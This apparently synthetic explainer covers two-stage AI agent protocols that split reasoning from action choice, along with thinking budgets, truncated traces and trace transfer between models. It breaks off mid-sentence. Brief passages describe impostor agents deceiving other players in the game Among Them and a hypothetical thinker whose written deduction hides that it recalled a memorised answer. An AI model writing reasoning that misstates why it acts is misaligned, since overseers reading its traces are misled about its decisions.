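# Two-stage agent protocols: separating an AI agent's reasoning from its choice of action, and what this does to evaluation

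## What a two-stage agent protocol is

A two-stage agent protocol splits each turn of an AI agent's work into two language model queries. In the thinking query, a model reasons about the situation and writes a thinking trace, which does not itself affect the outside world. In the action query, a model receives that trace and chooses one action, such as a move in a game or a command on a computer, which a program then executes. The two queries may go to the same model or to different ones.

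The design mainly interests people who evaluate agents, because it leaves a written record of reasoning alongside every action and lets them change the reasoning and the choice of action separately. It also adds a point where information can be lost, or passed on without affecting the action.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program called a scaffold, which builds the prompts, reads the outputs and executes the actions. The environment (a game, a website, a computer's command line) supplies an observation. The scaffold adds the observation to the context, the text the model will read, which normally also holds the instructions and the history so far. It then queries the model, extracts the action from the reply and executes it. Whatever the environment returns becomes the next observation.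 One pass through this loop is called a turn.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a compact notation for the loop. At turn t the agent has the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. It draws its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives every possible action a probability in that context.

Text-adventure games are a simple example because everything in the loop is text. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) collects 122 of them into a benchmark with a minimal scaffold. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a text-based game and should aim for the highest score, answering with a single short phrase such as "get lamp". The game's text enters the conversation as user messages and the model's commands as its earlier replies, for at most 100 turns.

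### The definition

Write x for the context at some turn. An agent that acts directly samples an action and nothing else:

a ~ p(· | x)

The tilde means "is a sample from", and p(· | x) is the model's probability distribution over replies to x. BALROG, another game benchmark, includes an agent of this sort called "naive". According to BALROG's documentation, acting with no extra reasoning is often suboptimal.

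An agent can also write its reasoning r and its action in one reply:

(r, a) ~ p(· | x)

*TextAtari* (2025), which turns Atari games into text, uses a prompt of this kind. The prompt tells the model to take a deep breath, think step by step, and return a JSON object (a set of labelled fields in a standard format) with the keys "thought process" and "action".

A two-stage protocol samples twice:

r ~ p₁(· | x)

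a ~ p₂(· | x′, h(r))

The thinker, p₁, is the model that answers the thinking query, and the actor, p₂, is the model that answers the action query. The handoff h determines how much of the trace reaches the actor, which could be all of it or only the last paragraph. The symbol x′ stands for the context the actor sees, which may be everything the thinker saw, only the latest observation, or nothing.

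A single reply that contains both the reasoning and the action is mathematically a special case of the two-stage protocol. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditional on the text before it, so the probability of a reply that contains r and then a is p(r | x) · p(a | x, r). This is the two-stage formula with the same model in both stages, x′ = x, and h(r) = r. Splitting the turn therefore changes nothing by itself, but it lets a builder give the actor a different instruction, model or sampling settings, or a shorter context. In practice the action query nearly always carries at least a new instruction, so p₂ is rarely quite the same distribution as p₁.

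The formula also shows how the trace could turn out not to matter. The overall probability of an action is a sum over all the traces that the thinker might have written:

P(a | x, x′) = Σᵣ p₁(r | x) · p₂(a | x′, h(r))

If x′ is empty, the actor's only information about the situation is h(r), so any detail the thinker left out can't affect the choice of action. If x′ = x, the actor has all the information it needs to choose an action without the reasoning. Its choice may then hardly vary with r, in which case the agent behaves much like one that acts directly, except that it also logs some reasoning.

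### One turn of a game

ALFWorld, one of the environments in TALES, is a household game in which the player can hold only one object at a time. The player is not told this rule, and every failed command returns the same message, "Nothing happens." Cui and colleagues found that agents often got stuck because they picked up something loosely related to the task and failed to infer that they had to put it down before taking the object they needed.

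Suppose an agent has to put a mug in the cupboard. It picked up a plate some turns ago, and its last command, "take mug", has just produced "Nothing happens." (The wording of the prompts and replies here is invented for illustration.) The scaffold sends the thinking query, which contains the history, that message and the instruction "Think about what to do next. Do not give a command yet." The thinker returns a trace: "The mug is here and the command looks right. I still have the plate. Maybe I can carry only one thing. I should put the plate down first." The last sentence is the trace's conclusion, the decision stated before any action is generated.

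The handoff in this example passes on the whole trace. The action query repeats the history, adds the trace and ends with "Reply with one short command." The actor returns "put plate on table". The scaffold sends that command to the game, which returns a line confirming the move. The next turn starts with that line in the context.

This turn can go wrong in several ways. The thinker might wrongly attribute the failure to spelling and conclude that it should try the mug again. The handoff might cut the trace off at a fixed length, before the conclusion. Or the actor might receive the right conclusion and still return "take mug". The game would print "Nothing happens" each time, so a log of commands alone would not show whether the thinker or the actor made the mistake.

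The scaffold also needs a rule for what to do with the trace afterwards. Cui and colleagues discarded the traces at every step when they ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can reason before it replies, and found that the reasoning at one step sometimes contradicted the reasoning at later steps. An agent run this way in the mug game would see on its next turn that it had put down a plate, but it would not see its reasons for doing so.

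### Where the design came from

The two-query form comes from question answering, where there is no environment to act on. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) elicited step-by-step reasoning from a model without showing it any worked examples. The reasoning prompt gave the question and began the answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continued from there. The answer prompt then joined the full reasoning prompt, the model's reasoning, and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completed the sentence, and a short program extracted the number.

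Kojima and colleagues prompted the model twice because their prompts had no worked examples, which would have shown the model how to end its answer so that a program could find it. The second prompt set the answer format instead. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems (MultiArith) and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder one (GSM8K). The baseline also had an answer prompt, so the gains came from the reasoning, not from the extra extraction step. Accuracy did not improve on commonsense questions.

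*Large Language Models are Pretty Good Zero-Shot Video Game Bug Detectors* (2022) adopted the same two steps for a classification task, with the added motive that written reasoning lets a person see at which step the model went wrong.

ReAct, from the same year, adds reasoning to the agent loop but keeps reasoning and actions in one stream of text. Yao and colleagues enlarged the agent's set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is then an action that changes nothing outside the context and returns no observation. The scaffold appends each thought to the context, where later thoughts and actions can draw on it. In question answering, thoughts and actions alternate. In long games, most moves don't need a thought, so the model chooses when to write one. The model continues the same text when it acts, so the protocol needs no handoff between reasoning and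 action. In tests, ReAct did better than the same model acting without thoughts.

The two-query form found a new use with the first reasoning models, in late 2024 and early 2025. Developers train these models to write out their reasoning in a separate block before the reply (native reasoning, as opposed to reasoning requested in a prompt). Several of the early ones were strong at mathematics but lacked function calling, the mechanism by which a model returns a structured request that a program can execute. A developer who tried to use it with OpenAI's o1 series got an error, and an answer in the forum thread *When o1, o1-preview, or o1-mini supports tools?* confirmed that o1-preview and o1-mini did not support it. The full o1 model did, as OpenAI announced in *o1 and new tools for developers* in December 2024. A month later, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that their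 own reasoning model could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and that its structured output was worse than that of existing models.

A builder who wanted to use such a model in an agent could let it generate its thinking first, then use a second query to get an action. Cui and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, but they mention it only in a footnote and don't explain why. Their games require only a short phrase, not a function call, so they more likely did it because of trouble with output format than because of the missing tool support.

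The gap has since closed. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes a later version of DeepSeek-R1 as supporting function calls and JSON output, and another DeepSeek model, V3.1-Terminus, as combining reasoning with tool use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had predicted in *Agent Models* that workflows in which a preset script triggers the switch from thought to action would gradually be replaced by models that learn, through training on whole tasks, when to call a tool in the middle of their reasoning. Such models no longer need the extra query, so using it is now a design choice.

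### The pattern in use

*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) is a text version of the party game Among Us. In the experiments, four crewmates try to finish their tasks and identify one impostor, who tries to eliminate them. In the phase where players move around the map, each agent first writes a plan and then selects from a list of available actions, such as moving to a connected room, doing a task or faking one. The planning query runs at temperature 1.0 and the selection query at 0.0.

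Temperature, T, controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). At T = 1 the agent samples from the model's own distribution, and at T = 0, the limiting case, it always takes the top-scoring token. An agent in *Among Them* can therefore form different plans in the same situation, but its move is nearly fixed once it has a plan, so almost all the variation between repeated runs of a situation comes from the plan. A single reply normally has one temperature throughout, so it cannot limit the randomness to the plan in this way.

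Reasoning can still end up in the output when an agent is queried twice. The discussion phase of the game also has two steps, in which the agent lists points and then writes a message to the other players. In one game, an impostor named Dave sent a message that began "As Dave the impostor, I'll craft a response", and the other players voted him out. Impostors gave themselves away in 31 of 640 games, either through this sort of slip or by admitting that they had faked a task. Crewmates directly picked up on it in only 8 of those games.

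Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić (2024) built the Talker-Reasoner architecture at Google DeepMind and tried it out as a sleep coach in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*. It resembles the protocol but is less strict. A slow Reasoner plans, calls tools and writes its beliefs about the user (goals, barriers, motivations) into memory as a structured record. A fast Talker reads the latest record and composes the reply. The record serves as h(r), but the Talker and Reasoner need not run in sync. The Talker may answer from a record that is one or more turns out of date, or wait for the Reasoner when the user asks for something complex, such as a full coaching plan. Unlike a thinking query in the strict sense, the Reasoner also acts on the world through its tools.

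Agno, a software library for building agents, offers the split as a setting. Agno's *Reasoning Agents* explains that a developer can name a separate reasoning model, which runs before the main model and passes its output on. In the example code, GPT-5.2 reasons and the older GPT-4.1 writes the response. The library has dropped the generic six-step prompting loop it once used to produce reasoning, and now accepts only models with native reasoning for the first stage. If a developer names any other model, the library skips that stage with a warning, so an evaluator who missed the warning would be testing a one-stage agent. The reasoning model also does not automatically get the main agent's tools, so it may reason about a situation it cannot investigate.

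### Why evaluators split the turn

One reason to separate the stages is to get valid output. An environment accepts only certain commands, and a model that is reasoning at length may bury its command in prose or break the required format. With a separate action query, the reasoning can take any form, and only one short reply has to follow the format. Cognify's *Agent Reasoning*, the documentation of another agent library, recommends reasoning first and formatting afterwards for this reason, in contrast to the common practice of putting both into one JSON object, as TextAtari does. *Among Them* goes further by giving the actor a list of options and checking every decision against the state of the game.

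Another reason to separate the stages is that an action query lets models take part even if they cannot call tools or keep to a format. An evaluator who wants to compare many models on the same games (Cui and colleagues ran 34 models) will have some like this. However, each turn needs an additional call and takes longer. Agno advises developers to measure the extra calls, the delay and the quality of the answers on their own tasks, and to start with the simpler set-up when one native reasoning model would do.

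The *Among Them* dashboard shows logs of each player's prompts, responses and available actions, so a researcher can read the plan next to the move. Yao and colleagues claimed that with ReAct, people can "inspect reasoning traces to understand the decision basis of model actions". In a two-stage protocol, whether the plan explains the move in this way depends on two separate properties.

Trace dependence is the degree to which changing the trace changes the action. Disclosure is the degree to which the considerations that produced a trace's conclusion appear in the trace. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that some of the models they tested had seen play-throughs of the adventure game *Zork* in training. A thinker might recall the right move from a play-through but write out a deduction from the map instead. If the actor followed that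 trace exactly, the reason in the log for its move would be wrong.

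## The first query: when the agent thinks and for how long

In the mug game, every turn began with a thinking query, and the thinker stopped once it had reached a conclusion. In a real scaffold, some turns need no new reasoning, and some traces run on until they hit a limit, so the builder has to choose when to send the thinking query and how many tokens to allow for it.

### Getting a trace

A scaffold can prompt the model to write a trace, as in the mug game. The trace is then an ordinary reply, so this works with any model. With native reasoning, a template wraps the request in fixed text that opens the thinking block, and the model reasons there until it generates a special closing marker. If the provider returns the block's contents, the scaffold can pass them to the action query as the trace.

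Models don't always produce the closing marker. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two families of open-weight models, kept reasoning on a fair number of prompts until they had filled their context, and never answered. Without a cap, their benchmark scores were close to zero. The report therefore limited thinking to 32,000 tokens, a generous but arbitrary figure, because Qwen's developer had not published one.

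### Budgets and forced closure

A developer who controls how the model generates text can enforce a token limit on its thinking during generation. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) counts the tokens in the thinking block and, when the count reaches the budget, sets the score of every token except the closing marker to −∞. The closing marker is then the only token with a nonzero probability, so the model has to close the block. It then writes its reply with the unfinished reasoning in its context.

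Two calls can also limit how long a model reasons. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) sets a maximum length for the first call. If the model reaches it, the second call supplies the partial trace, adds an end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:", and lets the model continue. For programming problems, the marker that opens a code block replaces those words. This is a small two-stage protocol in which the second stage receives a cut-off trace. It requires an interface that lets the caller intervene partway through the model's reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, could not run their interruptions on closed models because they had no such interface.

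Forced closure also changes what a score measures, because a model can fail by not solving a problem or by not stopping. *ThinkBit* (2026) compares compressed versions of a small Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With up to 32,000 tokens and no forced answer, a 0.52 GB version scored 39.0% and a 0.78 GB version in a common format scored 27.8%. When the program forced an answer after 16,000 thinking tokens, they scored 41.0% and 41.4%. The smaller version had led only because it finished more of its traces.

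### What an unfinished trace is worth

A trace's conclusion usually comes at the end, so it is the first thing a budget cuts off. The action query is left with partial calculations, options under consideration and perhaps an early guess.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured what happens when the reasoning and the answer have to share one limit. They gave Qwen3-8B 512 tokens for each problem in GSM8K, the school arithmetic set. The model finished its reasoning on 37.4% of the problems and got 99.0% of those right. On the rest, a program that searched the cut-off text for an answer found the right one 31.8% of the time. Overall accuracy was therefore

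0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

With its thinking mode switched off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit.

Giving the answer its own token budget recovers part of this loss. Nie and colleagues took 106 harder problems from MATH-500 where the model's reasoning always ran past 1,024 tokens. Searching the cut-off text for an answer gave 10.4% accuracy. Passing the same text to a separate non-thinking query, with up to 256 tokens for the answer, gave 35.8%. The model had already failed to finish these problems within 512 tokens in non-thinking mode, so the answer query probably didn't solve many of them without the partial reasoning.

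Wu and colleagues cut traces at different points on mathematics and programming problems, and found that accuracy generally rose with the share of the trace they kept. After a cut, the models often went on reasoning in the answer, a failure the researchers call reasoning leakage. When the cut came early on a hard problem, the answer could be ten times as long as usual. When told to write code immediately, models reasoned in the code comments. An action query that receives an unfinished trace could fail in the same way, with reasoning where the command should be. Asking the model to hurry was no safer, because on hard problems some models dropped their reasoning almost at once and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

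The value of a partial trace also depends on the model that reads it. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut off seven reasoning models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They then either sent the trace back to the same model in a separate request or gave the end of it to Jev, a decision model. Jev scores a fixed list of options without writing any text, much as an actor might choose among legal moves. If a reasoning model finished within the budget, its own answer counted for both methods.

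| Thinking budget (tokens) | Reasoning model answers | Jev answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% |

With no cap, the reasoning models averaged 76.9%. On questions cut at 1,500 tokens, Jev stayed about 8 points ahead when both read the same final 1,000 tokens, so its lead did not come from seeing a different part of the trace. Jev was already good at these questions. It scored 68.0% with no trace at all, higher than the 65.5% the reasoning models scored with 500 tokens of their own reasoning. A high score after a short trace is therefore weak evidence that the trace helped.

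Wang and colleagues also compared Jev's answers with and without the trace. With the first tenth of a trace, Jev changed 6.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong. With the last part of a complete trace, those figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the first tenth lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while the end of the trace raised it by 10.9 points. These tests used single questions, but an agent whose budget runs out early in a hard turn may also do no better than if it hadn't reasoned.

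### Reasoning in place of acting

An agent must also choose between reasoning further and acting, and a single command may reveal something that no amount of thinking could. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure how agents handle this choice. They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real issues from software projects by editing files and running code. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the log of each attempt and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly the agent favored its own reasoning over interacting with its environment.

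The judge looked for agents that planned at length without acting, issued several actions in a row without waiting for the results, or stopped because they had predicted an outcome instead of checking it. It wasn't told whether the fix had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the logs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer issues. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. The average score was 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for the others. A comparison between models can't show that overthinking caused the failures, because a weak model may both plan and code badly. Consistent with this, smaller models had higher scores.

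Repeated runs of one model are better evidence. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, fixed 21.0% of the issues in a single run. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%, and with three runs it fixed 30.3%. The score therefore helped pick out successful attempts even when the model stayed the same.

The overthinking score did not just measure the amount of reasoning. At high effort, o1 used more reasoning tokens than at low effort but had a slightly lower score (2.43 against 2.77). It also fixed more issues (29.1%), at a cost of $1,400 instead of $400. Native function calling lowered the high-effort version's overthinking score to 1.05 and raised its success rate to 47.7%. Some of what the judge counted as overthinking may therefore have been trouble writing actions as plain text. An action query that accepts only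 one command would at least stop the agent from issuing several actions in a row without checking the results.

### RACE: learning which turns need reasoning

Not every turn needs a new trace. In the mug game, a trace with a plan to put the plate down and then take the mug covers two turns. The agent could take the mug without thinking again if the scaffold had kept the trace in its context. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, a training method built around this idea.

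The first experiment measured how long earlier reasoning remains useful for choosing actions. It used successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In each run, the researchers picked a turn, kept the reasoning through that turn, and deleted all later reasoning, leaving the actions and observations in place. At each later turn, the model generated four new actions from the trimmed context. The recovery rate was the share of the four that matched the action from the original run. Some reasoning traces were enough to recover only the next action, while others were still enough several turns later.

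Generating actions for every possible deletion is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal. For a reference action a* of M tokens, they computed the mean log-likelihood that the model gives it in a context h:

ℓ(a* | h) = (1/M) Σₘ log π(a*ₘ | h, a*₁, …, a*ₘ₋₁)

The cost of deleting reasoning is then the fall in this value at turn j:

dⱼ = ℓ(aⱼ* | xⱼ, rⱼ) − ℓ(aⱼ* | x̃ⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the full context, rⱼ is the reasoning at that turn, and x̃ⱼ is the trimmed context. Since the action already exists, the model only has to score its tokens. Recovery rates were generally higher when the fall was smaller.

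RACE uses this signal to edit whole runs. Starting from the second turn, a program deletes one turn's trace and rescores that turn's action and all later actions. It keeps the deletion only if no action's log-likelihood falls by more than 0.001, or about 0.1% in the typical probability of a token. Then it moves on to the next turn, with the accepted deletions still in place. The program compares each new score with the score from the latest accepted version, so small losses can build up, but to no more than about 3% over a 30-turn run.

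Cheng and colleagues removed the needless traces from successful runs by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the edited runs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what it did in successful attempts. The program marked the needless traces in each successful attempt, and the training update ignored those tokens to avoid reinforcing them. An extra term in the training objective taught the model to close its thinking block immediately at those turns.

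The baseline below is ordinary fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. AppWorld contains everyday tasks in simulated apps, and DeepSearch contains questions that require searching for information. Token counts are averages per run.

| Benchmark | Success, ordinary training | Success, RACE | Reasoning tokens, ordinary training | Reasoning tokens, RACE | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
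| ScienceWorld | 74.55% | 73.28% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 32.3% |
| WebShop | 52.00% | 53.40% | 2,702 | 535 | 80.2% |
| AppWorld | 65.30% | 65.13% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 46.4% |
| DeepSearch | 35.75% | 35.00% | 2,163 | 822 | 62.0% |

The agent saved tokens in different ways on different tasks. On ScienceWorld it skipped reasoning at 70% of turns, but its remaining traces were about twice as long as after fine-tuning alone (273 tokens against 132). On DeepSearch it skipped only 6% of turns and wrote shorter traces instead. Cutting too much reasoning hurt performance on WebShop. When the training update included the needless traces instead of ignoring them, reasoning fell to 124 tokens per run and success dropped to 46.00%.

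Giving an untrained model the choice did not produce the same result. Cheng and colleagues tested a "Think Tool", which only gives the model a place to reason and which the model could call or skip before each action. Compared with having the same model reason before every action, the tool raised success on ScienceWorld from 18.52% to 19.63% but lowered it on WebShop from 15.60% to 14.00%. Success was also lower on AppWorld and DeepSearch. The tool did not consistently save tokens either. On ScienceWorld, reasoning rose from 2,210 to 2,426 tokens per run. A prompt that let the model skip reasoning at some turns had similarly mixed results.

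### PORA: when a longer trace pays

In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much reasoning to allow at each turn. From a saved point in a task, they ran the agent to the end twice, once with a short limit on the next reasoning trace and once with a long one. Both runs followed the same policy after that trace. They estimated the value of the longer trace from the differences in final success and total processing. This method can detect benefits that appear only later, such as when a few more tokens of reasoning prevent a wrong calendar entry that the agent would otherwise have to fix.

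A small controller learned to predict these differences and choose an allowance at each turn, with a penalty for using tokens that later turns might need. In the memory tests, where the agent answered questions from stored information, it had a total of 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 rounds. The short allowance was 128 tokens and the long one 1,024, so eight full-length traces would use up the total.

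Always granting the long allowance was not reliably better than always granting the short one. It raised success from 79.4% to 83.9% with one kind of memory store and from 71.0% to 74.8% with another, but lowered it from 74.2% to 73.5% with a third. Each allowance succeeded in 28 of 40 customer-service conversations. On 126 programming problems, the long allowance raised success from 68.3% to 73.0% but used four times as many tokens. The controller reached 73.8% with half as many tokens as the long allowance.

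That last gain in success amounts to one more problem solved. Yan and colleagues trained the memory controllers on at most two dozen pairs of runs. They report that PORA beat the best competing methods on the memory tests by 17.4 to 32.9 points. But the same agent with a fixed short allowance already beat those methods by 15.5 to 29.7 points, so most of the lead came from other parts of the agent.

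### Fixed thinking schedules in evaluation

A protocol that sends a thinking query at every turn fixes these choices in advance for every model it tests. An agent trained with RACE would have to write traces that it had learnt to leave out. It would use more tokens, and its score could rise or fall.

A fixed token budget can reverse the ranking of two models. When Nie and colleagues allowed 512 tokens for thinking and answer together, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on GSM8K and the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4%. The larger model finished only 0.7% of its traces within the limit. With thinking switched off, it scored higher than the smaller model, 95.5% against 93.1%. An evaluator can detect this problem by reporting how many traces hit the limit and repeating the test with a higher limit.

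With some current models, the evaluator can't fully control when the model thinks or for how long. Anthropic keeps adaptive thinking always on in Claude Fable 5.2, so the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. A request to turn thinking off or set a token budget for it returns an error. Developers can set an effort level instead, but Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that an effort level is not a thinking budget. OpenAI also offers effort levels, and at a given level its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to set the effort to "none".

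An actor model whose thinking can't be turned off may reason again before it chooses an action, whatever the trace contains. A compute-matched comparison, which allows both designs the same number of tokens, would have to count that extra reasoning. An evaluator who wants an actor that does no thinking of its own needs a model whose thinking can be turned off, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* gives the setting.

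## What the second query receives

After the reasoning stage ends, the scaffold builds the action query. The protocol's designer has to choose how much of the reasoning trace to pass on, what context to include, which model will receive them, and whether that model must answer immediately or may reason further. For many closed models, the provider limits the first choice by hiding the reasoning or returning only a summary.

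### The options in the mug game

The thinker's trace in the mug game was "The mug is here and the command looks right. I still have the plate. Maybe I can carry only one thing. I should put the plate down first." The second query would receive the following under each of four handoffs (the wording of the summary is invented).

| Handoff | What the actor reads | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
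| Full trace | All four sentences | Nothing |
| Summary | "The agent can hold one object and must free its hands." | The "maybe", and the plate |
| Conclusion only | "I should put the plate down first." | The reason for the decision |
| First half | "The mug is here and the command looks right. I still have the plate." | The decision |

Passing the full trace is the safe option when it is four sentences long. Native reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, and much of it may be ideas that the thinker tried and dropped, which the actor has to read and then ignore. Passing only the conclusion uses few tokens and reduces the actor's job to something close to translation, but the actor may be stuck if the conclusion can't be carried out as written. For example, if the conclusion is to put the plate on the table and the table is full, the actor could use the counter instead, but only if it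 knows that the plate just has to leave the agent's hands.

Leaving out the original observation causes a more practical problem. A game may list an object as "plate 2" and accept no other name. If the thinker wrote only "the plate", the actor has to guess the exact name.

A closed handoff makes the actor answer immediately, while an open one lets it continue the reasoning. The difference matters most when the trace is incomplete. Given only the first half of the trace above, a closed actor would quite likely return "take mug" again, since the reasoning up to that point is that the command looks right. An open actor might reason from the plate to the one-object rule by itself.

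The actor can also be a different model from the thinker, as in the coding tool Aider, which can use one model to plan a change and another to write the edit. The second model may be cheaper or better at keeping to a format, but it may be worse at following another model's reasoning. Two studies have measured how much of a trace's benefit remains when a different model reads it.

### Passing a trace to a weaker model

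Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RACE, had one model write a trace and another answer the same question with that trace in its context. Their paper, *Reasoning that Travels*, calls the first model the provider and the second the receiver. These correspond to the thinker and the actor, except that there is no environment. The experiment used three providers and four receivers, all small open-weight reasoning models, making twelve pairs.

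The questions came from three benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, with up to ten options. ZebraLogic has logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for instance, who lives in which house and what phone they own, and has to fill in the whole grid correctly. The models' scores with their own reasoning were:

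| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Provider | 84.44% | 81.22% | 96.04% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Provider | 76.67% | 83.17% | 79.58% |
| Qwen3-4B | Provider | 70.00% | 75.61% | 90.21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Receiver | 45.56% | 63.17% | 61.88% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Receiver | 40.00% | 63.41% | 10.21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Receiver | 36.67% | 61.95% | 24.58% |
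| Qwen3-0.6B | Receiver | 15.56% | 40.73% | 8.12% |

Each provider solved each problem once. A program then cut the reasoning into ten pieces of similar length, at sentence boundaries where possible, and joined them into ten cumulative prefixes, so the third prefix held roughly the first 30% of the reasoning. The receiver got the original problem with one of these prefixes as the start of its own thinking.

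In force-answer mode, the program closed the thinking block after the prefix and added a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is:". In free-generation mode, it left the block open, and the receiver continued reasoning from the end of the prefix before receiving the cue. The researchers sampled each condition five times and took the majority answer.

With the complete trace, the receivers nearly matched their providers. Averaged over all pairs and both modes, the gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Some of the ZebraLogic gap seems to come from receivers that broke the required answer format, so the gap may be a poor measure of reasoning.

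These gaps are very small for models this weak. Qwen3-0.6B solves only about one AIME problem in six alone, so it is unlikely to have followed the provider's work well enough to check it. A complete trace normally states its answer near the end, and a receiver only has to find and repeat that answer to get the same score.

### Copying the answer or finishing the problem

To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared the first prefix in which the trace explicitly stated the correct answer, a point they call answer leakage, with the first prefix at which the receiver answered correctly. They counted only cases in which the provider was right and the receiver was right at least once.

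On AIME in force-answer mode, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after leakage. The four receivers' accuracy curves were also almost identical when they read the same provider's traces, although their own AIME scores range from 15.56% to 45.56%. If the receivers had been doing the mathematics themselves, the better ones should have scored higher.

In free-generation mode the order reversed, and 88.11% of first correct answers came before leakage. In one problem, the provider first stated the answer 70% of the way through its trace. The forced receivers answered incorrectly until then, but several free-generation receivers had already solved the problem from shorter prefixes.

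The two modes differ because a forced receiver must answer straight after the cue, so if three steps of a derivation are missing, it can't write them out. It can repeat a number from the text or guess, and a guess between 0 and 999 is nearly always wrong. A free receiver can write the missing steps itself. If it does, a correct answer reflects its own ability as well as the trace, and an evaluator can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

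The program detected leakage on AIME by searching for the answer as a standalone number, so it would have flagged leakage too early whenever an intermediate result happened to equal the answer. That error would make forced receivers seem to copy more than they did, and it would hide some early successes by free receivers. Free receivers also got a new attempt at every prefix and can solve some of the problems without help, so part of the 88.11% doesn't depend on the trace.

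To see what a partial trace adds, the researchers looked at AIME problems that a receiver could not solve without a prefix but solved with one that ended before leakage. Another model labelled the 494 prefixes by how they mainly helped. It found that 235 gave an approach to the problem, 234 gave a concrete intermediate result, and 25 were mixed or unclear. In one problem, players remove one or four tokens, and the task is to find when the second player wins. The helpful prefix only defined a losing position and gave the rule for computing losing positions from smaller cases, and the receiver did the rest. The labels are rough, as the researchers checked 50 and agreed with 42.

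The other benchmarks don't fit the copying account as well. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of forced first correct answers came before the answer had appeared in the trace. The receivers differed in accuracy even without a trace and kept roughly the same order until close to the end, so they evidently knew some of the answers. On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of forced first correct answers came before the complete solution had appeared in one place in the trace, but by then 82.8% of the grid's cells had appeared on average. Free receivers first got the puzzle right when only 37.7% of the cells had appeared.

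An evaluator who pairs a strong thinker with a weak, closed actor may therefore be measuring almost only the thinker, at least on tasks where the actor couldn't have known the answer itself. That is useful if the thinker is the model under test. With an open actor, the logged trace covers only the first part of the reasoning, so the scaffold also has to record the actor's continuation to show how the agent reached its decision.

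### Stopping when several readers agree

The same data suggest how to decide how much of a trace to pass on without knowing the right answer. If several receivers give the same answer from a partial trace, the trace may already contain enough. Cheng and colleagues simulated a rule that stops the provider as soon as all the receivers agree, and a stricter rule that waits until they agree on the same answer for two prefixes in a row.

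On AIME with four forced receivers, the first rule used 67.83% of the provider's reasoning and scored 11.93 points below the provider. The stricter rule used 81.56% and scored 1.51 points above it. With only two receivers, the first rule scored 26.95 points below the provider. Agreement was a poor guide when it occurred before the answer had leaked into the reasoning. With four receivers, only 66.89% of agreements under the first rule came after leakage, compared with 91.67% under the stricter rule.

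The reported percentages overstate the savings because they count only the provider's tokens. They exclude the computation used in running the receivers at every prefix, including the additional reasoning each receiver writes in free-generation mode.

### CoT-X: choosing what to keep

A prefix is a crude way to shorten a trace, since it always discards the end. In *CoT-X*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to select the important parts instead. They used four sizes of DeepSeek-R1 and four of Qwen3, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They paired every model as thinker with every model as answerer, for 64 pairs. The answerer read the question and a shortened trace. The test set was 7,501 five-option questions from Japanese licensing exams for medicine, pharmacy, nursing and other health professions.

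Their program splits the trace into segments and gives each segment s a score:

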